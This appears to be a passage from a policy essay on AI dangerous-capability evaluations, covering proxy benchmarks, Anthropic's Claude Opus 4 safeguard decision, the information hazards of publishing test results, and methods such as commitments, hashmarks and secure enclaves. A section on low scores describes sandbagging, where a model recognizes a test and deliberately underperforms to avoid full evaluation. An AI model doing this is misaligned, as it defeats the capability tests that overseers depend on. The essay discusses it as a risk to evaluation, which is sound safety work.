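|---|---|
| Anthropic | Four times the effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements, since the last full assessment |
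| Magic | More than 50% on LiveCodeBench, a programming test |
| Naver | Three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |
| Microsoft | "Frontier capabilities" on a set of leading indicators, checked at least every six months |
| Meta | "Sufficient performance" in a first round of tests |
| G42 | Preliminary tests that cannot rule out a hazardous ability |

Magic, a coding startup, is the only one of the six companies to name a benchmark score as a trigger for full testing, and the benchmark measures ordinary programming. The triggers at Anthropic and Naver depend on how much a model has changed, regardless of how close it is to having dangerous capabilities. These triggers are less precise than a good proxy, but they don't fail if a proxy proves invalid.

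*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identifies the benchmarks behind some of these plans. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, names LAB-Bench and WMDP's biology questions as preliminary tests for biological threats, and Cybench and eyeballvul for cyberattacks. G42 doesn't specify what score on any of them would cause concern. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that helped write G42's framework, so they had little reason to exaggerate this omission.

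xAI lists the benchmarks VCT, WMDP, BioLP-bench and Cybench, but its limit for biology and chemistry is that a model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. This measures whether the model refuses, so a model could do better on the VCT than any virologist and still be within the limit.

None of the companies publishes the figures needed to check a trigger. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Without that definition, an outsider can't tell how serious a company considers it when a trigger fails to flag a model that needs full testing.

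*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) publishes threshold scores, called "yellow lines", based on the performance of human experts. For protocol troubleshooting, the yellow line is an error rate of 41.3%, the average of the experts' error rates on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA. A model with a lower error rate has crossed the line. Expert performance is a convenient threshold, but there is no particular reason why danger should begin there, so it is safer to follow METR's advice and set the threshold well below expert performance.

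The choice of benchmark can matter as much as the choice of score. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) reports that Nova Premier scored 84% on WMDP's biology questions, only two points more than its predecessor, Nova Pro. On BioLP-bench, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols, the score rose from 10% to 23%. A developer who checked only WMDP would have seen almost no change between the two models.

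Amazon followed its automated tests with studies of human uplift, but such studies were rare. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a study for only one of seven other developers, Anthropic. Even Anthropic didn't have triggers for every danger. By November, it was running Cybench, another cyber benchmark called CyberGym and 23 private hacking challenges, but it had no formal cyber threshold, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

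### The Claude Opus 4 decision

Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is the best-documented case of a company acting on such scores. Anthropic had to decide whether the model needed its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes similar thresholds at other companies.

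In the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, Anthropic gives the results beside the lines it had drawn:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift trial on planning | Acceptable up to 2.8× | 2.53× |
| Two long virology tasks for agents | Safe below 50%, dangerous above 80% | 83% and 72% |
| VCT | Expert average of 22.1% | Above the line |
| Private weapons questions | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
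| Four parts of LAB-Bench | Human level on all four | Human level on three |

In the uplift trial, groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, and the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42%. Every participant made at least one critical error.

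Opus 4's ratio of 2.53 was below the 2.8 threshold, but Anthropic judged it too close to rule the danger out. The arithmetic supports that judgment. The scores have margins of 11 to 13 points. If these are standard deviations among participants and each group had nine people, the 95% interval runs from about 1.7 to 3.7 for Opus 4, which includes the threshold, and from about 1.1 to 2.5 for Sonnet 4, which is entirely below it. If the margins are standard errors, the intervals are much wider and the trial couldn't have shown that either model was below the threshold. Anthropic had also tested an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4.

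The trial's thresholds made it almost impossible to show that a model was dangerous. The fivefold threshold was probably unreachable, as Ho and Berg pointed out, and the alternative threshold, a raw gain of 0.8, would have required a score of 105%.

Anthropic also had evidence from outside the trial. Outside experts who questioned the model for three days reported substantially increased risk in some parts of the weapons pathway, and the model scored above the cutoff for danger on one virology task. But it did slightly worse than its predecessors on the private weapons questions. Anthropic says in *Activating ASL3 Protections* that it had not yet determined whether Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards. It adopted them anyway because its policy requires them unless it can show that a model is far enough below the threshold.

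The protections included more than 100 security controls against theft of the model and classifiers that block a narrow class of weapons-related conversations. Anthropic had begun preparing them while its best model still didn't need them, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). They required some extra computing and blocked some questions from honest users, but Anthropic could remove the protections if later tests showed the model didn't need them.

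Because these safeguards were ready, Anthropic could act on a worrying score without waiting a year for a laboratory trial. Active Site's trial later included Opus 4 among its models and found no significant difference in its main outcome, so the score may have been a false alarm, though acting on it would then have done little harm.

### Knowing how far away danger is

While models are weak, there is a good argument for using easy tests. A model that fails an easier version of a dangerous task will almost certainly fail the harder one, so passing the easy test serves as an early warning. Easy tests can also show which weak models are improving, whereas a very hard test scores them all near zero. Even poor elicitation is acceptable if the developer leaves a large enough safety margin and either has the full test ready when the warning comes or is willing to pause until it is.

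The objection is that the developer has to know how far the model is from danger, which a weak test may not show. For instance, the margin has to cover the difference between poor and excellent elicitation, but a developer that has only tried poor elicitation doesn't know how big that difference is.

One way to decide is to compare the model with one that has already been tested. G42 presumes that its model is below a danger threshold if it scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than an outside model that evaluators have found to be definitely below that threshold. METR's template allows a similar argument from general capabilities. This approach is reasonable for a chat model trained in the ordinary way, but it depends on somebody having tested the reference model thoroughly, and it fails for specialized models.

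Comparing each model with the one before it is riskier, because small gains can add up undetected. Anthropic had no human baseline for one set of biology questions, so it treated Claude Opus 4 scoring similarly to Claude Sonnet 3.7 as weak evidence of safety. Opus 4 scored 45% and Sonnet 3.7 scored 41%, a difference well within the noise. Five such increases would total 20 points, even if none was noticeable on its own. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling effect." Comparing every new model with the same reference model would avoid it.

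In biology, proxy scores no longer help the leading companies decide which models need full testing. Models like the unreleased one that outscored SecureBio's experts exceed any threshold set at or below expert level, so they would all need full testing. Proxy scores are still useful to smaller developers, and to larger ones for dangers where their models remain weak.

Frameworks have continued to change. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has "Tracked Capability Levels" as well as "Critical" ones. But in 2026 the developer of Beam still relied on a small planning trial, so a better second stage is not yet standard.

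### Why a low score may be wrong

Weak elicitation is the most common cause. On the same biology questions, Opus 4 averaged 45%, but it scored 81% when Anthropic counted the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic considered the average more realistic because an attacker wouldn't know which of the 30 answers was right. That is fair for a novice asking about biology, but in cybersecurity an attacker can test whether each attempt works, so the best-of-many score is the better measure there.

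OpenAI's framework treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do, because people keep finding better tools and prompts. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires companies that sign it to minimize under-elicitation in their full evaluations, but METR's review shows that the "lighter-touch" tests they run between full evaluations are exempt. A company could therefore decide not to look further because of a poorly elicited score. The code reduces this risk by requiring a full assessment before a model goes on the market.

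Refusals can also look like inability. A model that could answer 60% of the questions but refuses half of them at random will score 30%. That score is misleading if users can get around the refusals, especially if anyone can download the model and train them away. Developers usually test a "helpful-only" version without safety training, but that version isn't always stronger. On one of the virology tasks, the final public versions of the Claude 4 models outscored the helpful-only versions. The safest course is to test both and use the higher score.

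Some scoring systems combine what a model knows and what it refuses to answer into one score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* sets a second yellow line, for hazardous biological knowledge, at a safety score of 55%. The published figures fit a plain average of four numbers: the error rates on WMDP and a protein toxicity test, and the refusal rates on two sets of harmful questions. If that is the formula, a model that got 84% on WMDP, matched the toxicity standard and refused every harmful question would average 59% and count as safe. Experts score only 60.5% on WMDP's biology questions. Even so, most of the models tested crossed the yellow line.

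A model may also recognize that it is being tested and deliberately do worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI lists it as a research subject because it would undermine capability tests in general. Two-stage testing is particularly vulnerable because the first stage consists largely of well-known public questions that look like a test, and a model that underperforms on them never reaches the full evaluation. Poor elicitation can affect any model, but deliberate underperformance requires some skill, so it is most likely in the models that most need a full test. Developers who forecast scores from training compute can partly protect against this by investigating results that fall far below the forecast.

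### Why a high score may be wrong

Public questions and answers leak into training data, and a model can then recall an answer without having the skill. Private tests can be affected too. Anthropic found that models could do very well on some of its computational biology tasks by searching the literature or remembering published results, although the tasks were meant to measure how a model would analyze a new pathogen, which would have no published results.

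Developers can also train a model towards a benchmark, either deliberately or because they want it to be good at biology questions. Training on similar questions raises the score more than the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

In a two-stage system, an inflated score leads to an unnecessary full test, which is much less serious than a miss (49 times less in the invented example). A developer shouldn't dismiss a high score just because some questions may have leaked. It can check how much the score drops on new questions, and run the full test if it can't find out.

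Frequent false alarms do harm by giving a company a reason to raise the trigger or stop using it. Anthropic learned little more from the VCT once even Sonnet 3.7 had passed the expert average. Stelling and colleagues found that Google DeepMind has removed the fixed evaluation schedule from its framework and now promises only "regular" evaluations. Either change may be justified, but outsiders can't tell unless the company publishes the old trigger, the new one and the evidence for moving it.

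## What publishing test results can give away

Outsiders could check a company's trigger if the company published the hazardous test behind it, but attackers could then read the test too. Researchers who validate a proxy have the same problem, because the most convincing study would include the hazardous questions, every model's score and samples of their answers, and some of that could help someone build a weapon.

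### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He lists six forms, and four of them apply to AI tests:

- A *data hazard* is specific content, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen.
- An *idea hazard* is a general idea that a skilled person can turn into a working plan without further details. Proof that something is possible can be enough.
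- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing out which facts matter most, even if all of them are already public.
- A *template hazard* comes from giving people an example to imitate.

The other two concern what a message reveals about its sender and how vividly the sender words it.

Attention hazards are easy to underrate. An attacker has to find a good way to do harm among many possible ones, so experts who publish a list of the worst vulnerabilities shorten the search. Secrecy can also draw attention when people notice it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it.

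Biosecurity researchers have applied these ideas to their own field. Li and colleagues cite two such papers, from 2018 and 2019, to explain why they didn't build WMDP from sensitive information.

### What a validation study could disclose

A hazardous question can help an attacker even without its answer, because a good question identifies an obstacle that a real project would face. Li and colleagues were cautious even about naming topics, and wrote that they could not publicly list every area of dual-use biology. Withholding the answers also protects less than it used to. The best models now answer more than half of the Virology Capabilities Test correctly, so an attacker with a list of similar questions could get many correct answers from a model but wouldn't know which ones they were.

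Publishing an expert-checked answer key would remove that doubt for every question it covers, even for novices who can't recognize wrong advice. A developer could also use the key to train a model by rewarding correct answers. Outsiders need to see the answers to find mistakes in them, but a handful of independent experts can do this in private, so the case for withholding the key is strong.

*Transcripts* are mainly a template hazard. A record of someone succeeding with a model's help shows which prompts worked and how the person recovered from bad advice, which can be instructive even if the task was harmless. Transcripts are also very useful to other researchers, as the later analysis of the Active Site trial showed. Sharing them with vetted researchers would preserve most of that benefit.

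An attacker could use a *breakdown of the steps* AI helps with to decide which parts of a project to give to a model and which need a hired expert. The Frontier Model Forum wanted to restrict such interpretations to trusted networks. Hong and colleagues nevertheless published results for 22 laboratory steps and described where participants had trouble getting accurate help from the models. I think that was reasonable, since the virus was harmless and the findings about particular models will soon be out of date. The steps people find hard will change more slowly, so a similar breakdown for a dangerous pathogen would be much more sensitive.

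An attacker could use a *ranking of models by hazard* to choose a model. Most of that information is already public. General capability predicts hazardous scores fairly well, so an attacker who picked the best general model would rarely choose badly. A hazard ranking adds the exceptions, such as a small model that is unusually good at the dangerous task, but researchers need those same exceptions to tell whether a proxy measures anything beyond general capability.

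Removing the models' names from a chart wouldn't conceal which model is which if their proxy scores were public. In Meta's comparison of four models, only gpt-oss-120b scored 40.7% on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anyone could find the unlabeled point at 40.7% and read off the model's score on the more hazardous test. This matters most for models that anyone can download, because nobody can withdraw them. If a company runs the model on its own servers, researchers can warn the company and give it time to improve its safeguards before they publish.

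### A validated proxy as a training target

The least obvious thing that published results can give away is the correlation itself. If researchers show that a public quiz closely tracks the ability to help with a biological weapon, a developer who wants a harmful model gains an easy-to-measure score to maximize, and the work looks innocent because the quiz contains nothing dangerous. Li and colleagues removed sensitive content from WMDP partly to stop attackers from repurposing it, but that doesn't address this risk. They also published a link of this kind in their unlearning experiment. An attacker could try to raise both the public and the private scores instead of lowering them.

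To estimate the developer's gain, suppose it trains 100 variants of a model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. If proxy and target scores follow bell curves and correlate at r among the variants, the chosen variant's target score will be about 2.5 × r standard deviations above the average.

| Correlation among variants | Expected gain on the target, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
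| 0 (no better than a random choice) | 0 |
| 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 0.50 | 1.25 |
| 0.90 | 2.26 |
| 1 (a perfect test of the target) | 2.51 |

The published correlation would usually overstate this gain. Researchers calculate it across models of very different general capability, but variants of a single model are about equally capable, so the partial correlation, which holds general capability constant, is a better guide. In the earlier invented example, the correlation was 0.90 but the partial correlation was 0.14, so a developer relying on that proxy would gain 0.35 standard deviations, not 2.26. Proxies that track the target even among equally capable models are the most useful to both evaluators and this developer.

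Validation also helps the developer only if it changes what the developer does. A developer with only one plausible proxy would probably have used it anyway. If two proxies correlate with the target at 0.6 and 0.2, choosing between them at random gives an average gain of 1.0, while choosing with knowledge of which is better gives 1.5. A study that compares many proxies and identifies the best therefore reveals more than a study of one.

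The risk is even smaller if the developer can measure the dangerous capability directly. In cybersecurity, it can usually do this by building a practice network and letting the model attack it. Even runs on the Zero Energy range were cheap, so using a quiz instead would save little money. A state weapons program could also have its own virologists write hazardous questions.

Laboratory uplift is much harder to measure. Even a state couldn't repeat the Active Site trial for 100 variants of a model, but a validated quiz would let it discard most of them in an afternoon. The quiz would be most useful to a group that can train models but has no experts to write or mark a test. There are probably few such groups, and many of them would find it easier to use an existing model. Publishing test results therefore carries a risk, mainly in biology, but it seems smaller than the risk from publishing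 hazardous questions and answers.

A more common problem may come from developers with no bad intentions. Once they know which proxy regulators trust, they can train their models to do badly on it while the dangerous capability stays the same.

### Who reviews publication

The WMDP team let any one expert veto a question. The legal review that followed covered the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which apply to military technology, and the Export Administration Regulations, which apply to goods and information with both civilian and military uses. Publication can be unwise even if this kind of review establishes that it is legal.

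A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing the Active Site trial and authorized publication. According to Hong and colleagues, two funders had one seat each, and one of them was the Frontier Model Forum. An industry body of AI developers therefore had a say in whether a study of AI models was published. The main result was no significant uplift, which developers could welcome, so a trial that found a large effect would be a better test of the board's independence.

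Scientists make similar decisions when they talk to reporters. In April 2026, biosecurity experts told *The New York Times* about worrying exchanges with chatbots. According to the local news site SFist, the Stanford microbiologist David Relman said one chatbot had answered questions he "hadn't thought to ask it." SFist doesn't name the chatbot or the pathogen involved.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that such answers reflect public information and don't enable real-world harm. Saying that the information is public is a weak defense, because picking out the useful parts of a huge literature is a form of help, as Bostrom's idea of an attention hazard implies. The companies may be right that the answers don't enable harm, but readers can't judge this because Relman and the *Times* left out the necessary details, with good reason.

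### The dispute over cryptography

AI companies faced the same choices in 2026 over cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described two attacks researchers had found with Claude Mythos Preview. One was on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken* reports that this attack cut the estimated effort of breaking HAWK's smallest version by a factor of about 67 million, and that HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. The attack affected no system in use, so publishing it did very little harm, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard.

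Anthropic was more careful with its next results, on newer encryption designed to resist quantum computers. It gave them to outside cryptographers on November 16 and published them on November 30, according to Eurasia Review's *When AI Makes News Faster Than Science Can Explain It*. In those two weeks, rumors spread that AI had broken RSA-2048, a widely used encryption method. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, describes how one person who said he had been briefed posted a *hash* of a paper's title. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and it is supposed to conceal that text. But anyone can compute the hashes of likely titles and look for a match, and someone had recovered the title by the next morning.

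The published attack turned out to be harmless in practice. It would need a quantum computer and more operations than there are atoms in the observable universe, according to Hindustan Times' *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?*, and faster attacks already existed. One critic quoted by thezvi called the secrecy "shameful" for causing unnecessary panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, instead blames the people who speculated, and praises the review by outside cryptographers. Two weeks is a short time for such a review, so I mostly agree with Knodel. But Anthropic could have said early on, without releasing any proofs, that RSA-2048 wasn't involved.

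A second set of findings was more serious. On December 2, US agencies warned that AI discoveries affected some cryptography already in use, but they didn't identify the methods. The National Security Agency (NSA) had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to limit this research to small teams working closely with the agency, according to HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*.

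On December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the government and restricted access to the findings, and they would not publish their methods or even the exact dates they made the discoveries. They defended the testing, saying that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

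Reports disagree about whether the research stopped. The Block's *NSA weighs restrictions on AI-powered cryptography research* (2026) relays a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused it at the NSA's request. The agency was also considering security clearances for the researchers and a right to see important findings first. But *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, takes the joint statement, which doesn't mention a pause, to mean that testing continues.

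Goldwasser's argument is about doing research, so someone can accept it and still want to keep the methods secret. Her essay also called for careful disclosure. Two companies found weaknesses separately within months, which suggests others will find some too. That is a good reason to keep looking, but it also means secrecy won't last.

Temporary secrecy is still valuable here because defenders can use the time to move to replacement standards, which already exist. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Nobody can replace human biology this way, so there is no obvious date after which the answer key to a hazardous biology test becomes safe to publish.

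### What secrecy costs

People have to act on claims they can't check. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, complained that he had to make decisions about its security based on "whisper networks," according to The Block. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that there was a new and valid discovery, which is better than having only the companies' word, but Buterin still can't tell from that how long Ethereum has.

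Some claims are easy to check once the evidence is available. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) points out that anyone could run the code for the HAWK attack on a weaker version of the scheme and see it recover the keys within hours. The second July result, a faster attack on a reduced version of the AES cipher, was harder to verify. A computer can check a proof, but human experts still have to decide whether the theorem means what people think it means. A claim about a proxy and a secret test is more like these harder cases, because the calculation might be flawless even if the secret questions measure the wrong thing.

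Secrecy also lets different groups repeat the same mistake. The WMDP questions were public, so O'Brien and colleagues could show that models often guess the answers from the options alone. If five companies commission private quizzes from writers with the same habits, all five quizzes may contain the same flaw, and their matching results will look like confirmation. Failed attempts are worth sharing too. The cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's results asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort went into each.

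If evaluators withhold their results, defenders may also learn of a weakness too late. HAWK's designers could act within a day because they had the details. A company that sells synthetic DNA can't fix a gap in its screening if the evaluators who found it tell no one. The evaluators can tell the company privately, though, without publishing a report.

The most troubling drawback of withholding results is that people who control the evidence can hide what embarrasses them and cite safety as the reason. In October 2024, about 40 researchers at an exercise run by a US government standards agency found 139 new ways around the safeguards of AI systems. The agency never published the report on the exercise. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, people familiar with the matter said the agency withheld it to avoid conflict with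 the incoming Trump administration. Publishing ways to evade safeguards can be dangerous, so an official could have cited safety instead, and outsiders would have had trouble telling whether that was the real reason.

### A rule for deciding

Bostrom catalogs the harms of information and deliberately leaves open how to weigh them against the benefits. A simple rule is to publish an item if

B > q × H

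B is the extra benefit of publishing the item instead of sharing it only with trusted reviewers. H is the harm an attack would do, and q is how much publication raises the chance of that attack, after allowing for what attackers would have learned anyway.

If publishing a set of questions would bring $5 million in extra benefits and an attack would do $100 billion of harm, publication is justified only if it raises the chance of an attack by less than 1 in 20,000. Nobody can estimate the added risk that precisely, so the rule is more useful when either the extra benefit or the added risk is close to zero. Publishing an answer key has little extra benefit because a few outside experts can find most of the errors. Publishing the number of models in a study adds practically no risk. Exceptions in a hazard ranking and step-by-step results for dangerous work are harder to judge, and a review board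 should decide those case by case.

Researchers can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one, which favors waiting when they are unsure. They should set a date for reconsidering, because otherwise a delay easily becomes permanent.

The risk of wrongly publishing a finding also grows with the number of groups that have it. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe to publish, the chance that at least one of them publishes is 41%. A joint board would reduce that risk, but it could also suppress a result that all its members dislike. Some members should therefore have nothing to gain from silence, and the board should have to disclose that a result exists even when it withholds the contents.

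Eurasia Review suggests that review groups issue short, dated statements of what they know, what remains confidential and what anyone needs to do. It cites the European Space Agency, which published a 2.8% chance of an asteroid impact in 2025 and cut it to 0.001% a week later as observations improved. A similar statement about a proxy could give the number of models tested, the proxy's correlation with the hazardous test and the uncertainty in it, who checked the hazardous test, and why the rest is private, though readers would still have to trust whoever held the test.

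## Ways to show a correlation without revealing the hazardous test

Suppose an evaluator runs a public virology quiz and a secret hazardous test on 20 models and finds that the scores correlate at 0.90. It wants outsiders to believe this without seeing the secret test's questions, its answers or any model's score on it. Unlearning experiments and trials of harmless related tasks can give indirect evidence of a link, but nobody can measure the correlation itself without running the secret test.

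### A trusted evaluator

The simplest solution is a *trusted evaluator*, a body that may hold both the hazardous test and the model access needed to run it, and that reports only agreed results. A government institute such as AISI could do this, or a nonprofit such as SecureBio. With 20 models, the work could go as follows:

1. The evaluator publishes its plan before testing anything. The plan lists the models and their versions, the proxy, the formula for the correlation, the prompts and tools each model will get, and how refusals will count.
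2. It seals the hazardous test by publishing a digital fingerprint of the file, which would expose any later change to the questions.
3. It runs both tests on every model under the same conditions.
4. A reviewer from another organization, with permission to read the hazardous test, checks the questions, reads a sample of the models' answers and recalculates the result from the raw scores.
5. The evaluator publishes the numbers that the plan promised, whatever they turn out to be, and no others.

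The plan has to come first because an evaluator who chooses the models afterwards can often pick ones that produce the result they want. In Wang and colleagues' audit of safety benchmarks, leaving out one developer's models could change a correlation substantially.

The published result might be a correlation of 0.90 across 20 models, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.96. In the plan, the evaluator should also commit to publishing the partial correlation, which holds general capability constant, because an evaluator hoping to promote its proxy would be tempted to leave out a low one. If it were 0.14, its interval would run from about −0.34 to 0.56, so 20 models couldn't show whether the proxy was any better than an ordinary benchmark.

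This method hides the questions, answers, transcripts and individual scores, but it gives outsiders no proof that the reported correlation is correct, so those who distrust both organizations have no reason to believe it.

The coefficient also reveals information about the hazardous scores. Anyone who knows the models' public proxy scores can use a correlation of 0.90 to estimate their hazardous scores, with a typical error of 0.44 standard deviations. If the two tests ranked the models identically, publishing a rank correlation of 1 would reveal the whole hazard ranking. Cryptography cannot prevent this, because a valid proxy is supposed to predict the hazardous score.

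### Evidence that only the evaluator sees

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much can depend on the withheld material. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (October 2026) read the company's internal version of the report and assessed its argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

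A reader of the public version could have reached the same conclusion for a worse reason. The reason matters because good monitoring might also keep the risk low for the next model, but limited capability won't.

The same thing could happen with a proxy. Suppose the two tests correlate at 0.90, but the transcripts show that the stronger models answered most of the hazardous questions by recalling one paper that had leaked into their training data. The coefficient would be correct, but we could learn little from it about hazardous tasks the paper doesn't cover. So the second reviewer has to read the answers as well as check the arithmetic.

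Extra evidence can also make an evaluator less worried. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's previous risk report, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have rejected one section's conclusion based on that section's evidence alone. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a "no", which nobody could have found from a summary.

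The terms of access also matter. For the October review, Anthropic could redact any passage or veto publication. It did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all their conclusions.

METR's next assessment was more restricted. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the material could help other AI developers move faster.

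This is close to what a trusted evaluator would do with a hazardous test, and the reaction was mixed. One skeptic wrote that the report "is missing too much," according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Ajeya Cotra of METR had objected to such arrangements in general before the report came out. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

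This objection applies less to a correlation than to a judgment about the pace of research, because the evaluator can fix the whole calculation in advance. But someone still has to judge whether the hazardous test is any good, and outsiders can't see the evidence for that judgment.

In biology, the evaluator best suited to the job had weaker publication rights than METR. Anthropic was setting up three tiers of access in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR, in the top tier, could publish without approval, subject to narrow redactions that it could challenge in public. SecureBio, which was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons, was in the lowest tier and needed Anthropic's approval to publish, though Anthropic said it would consider expanding those rights. An evaluator that needs approval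 can't promise to publish a correlation whatever it turns out to be.

### Sealing the test

The fingerprint in step 2 is a *cryptographic commitment*. The evaluator publishes a hash of the test file, and even a tiny change to the file would produce a completely different hash. Because people can check guesses against a plain hash, as they did with the cryptography paper's title, the evaluator first adds a long random string:

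commitment = hash(test + random string)

The evaluator can commit to a test without revealing it by publishing a hash of the test combined with a secret random string. Without the string, nobody can use the hash to check a guess at the test's contents, or even to confirm that a stolen copy is real. Later, the evaluator gives a reviewer the test and the string. If the reviewer computes the same hash, the test hasn't changed since the evaluator published the commitment.

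That is all it proves. An evaluator could seal a bad test, or seal a good one and never run it.

Commitments are more useful if the evaluator seals each question separately, because a second panel of experts can then check the test's quality from a sample. Suppose a test has 300 questions and the panel asks to see 20, chosen at random after the sealing. If 10% of the questions are flawed, the panel has an 89% chance of seeing at least one flawed question. It reads only a fifteenth of the test, which limits what it could leak.

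### Publishing hashed answers

Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, proposed letting anyone run the test. A hashmark is a list of readable questions with a hash in place of each answer. To make one, several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions, and the expert hashes their own answers to those too. The auditor publishes only the questions on which the hashes agree. Anyone can then hash a model's answer and check whether it matches the published hash. The auditor never learns the answers, so no single person has to know them all.

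The evaluator in the earlier example wanted nobody to check guesses, so it could hide the test using a random string. But a hashmark has to let people check answers, which also lets an attacker check guesses.

Bricman's main defense is slow hashing. With the settings he suggests, each guess takes about a minute on one processor core, which he expects would make guessing take too much computation to be practical. Including the question in each hash also forces an attacker to start again for every question.

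We can't be very confident that slow hashing would keep a test's answers secret. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports paying $0.19 an hour for a four-core cloud machine. At that price, trying every name on a list of 10,000 chemicals would cost about $8. The search would take a week on one core, or ten minutes on 1,000 cores. Making the hash ten times slower would raise the price to $80, but it would also make every legitimate test ten times slower. Slow hashing protects a long, random password because there are too many possibilities to try, but the answer to a factual question often comes from a short list.

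Hashmarks don't work for questions with few possible answers, because an attacker can try them all. A four-choice question takes at most four minutes to crack, and a question that asks which of five statements are true has only 32 possible answers. Most benchmarks in common use therefore couldn't become hashmarks.

AI models make guessing cheaper still. Bricman acknowledges that an attacker could ask a model for its most likely answers and try those first. At the price above, trying a model's best 100 answers to each of 300 questions would cost about $24, and the attacker would then know which answers were right. Bricman replies that getting the knowledge from a hashmark only has to cost more than getting it elsewhere, and that a model with the right answer among its first 100 already has some of that knowledge. This argument was more persuasive in 2023, when models were much worse at expert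 questions.

A hashmark is also mostly limited to testing recall of facts. Changing one character of an answer changes its hash, so each question needs a single answer with a standard form, such as the name of a chemical. Most troubleshooting and planning questions have no such answer.

The questions themselves stay visible and may draw attention to dangerous topics. Bricman gives the example of terrorists who took up biological weapons only after their enemies kept saying how easy such weapons were to make. He suggests adding less sensitive questions to dilute the attention, but this weakens the measurement. If only 10% of the questions concern dangerous knowledge, a model could score 90% without knowing any of it.

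A hashmark's one advantage here is that outsiders can run it on any model they can download and calculate the correlation themselves. In doing so, they learn each model's score on the hazardous test. For closed models, they would have to rely on the developer, who could lie, as Bricman points out.

### Secure enclaves

An evaluator who tests a closed model through its developer's service has to send the hazardous questions to the developer's computers. The developer could keep them, or train the next model on them. Giving the evaluator a copy of the model instead risks leaking a model worth billions of dollars.

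A *secure enclave*, or trusted execution environment, can keep both secrets. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the machine's owner can't read what is inside. Schnabl and colleagues built a working version for AI benchmarks, which works like this:

1. The evaluator and a regulator agree on the test and on the code that will mark it.
2. The enclave starts up from a published program and creates a new encryption key. The chip signs a statement of exactly which program is running.
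3. The developer and the evaluator check the statement. The developer then sends the encrypted model, and the evaluator sends the encrypted test.
4. The enclave decrypts both, runs the test and produces a single overall score.
5. It publishes a signed record that links the score to the hashes of the model, the test and the marking code.

The record shows what score a specific model got on a specific test, without revealing the questions to the developer or the model to the evaluator.

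Schnabl and colleagues tried this with 500 prompts from each of three ordinary benchmarks, using Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Running the model in the enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same number of ordinary processor cores and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for AI. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's headline figure for this ratio, 21.7, is the ratio of the ordinary cores' cost to the GPU's.

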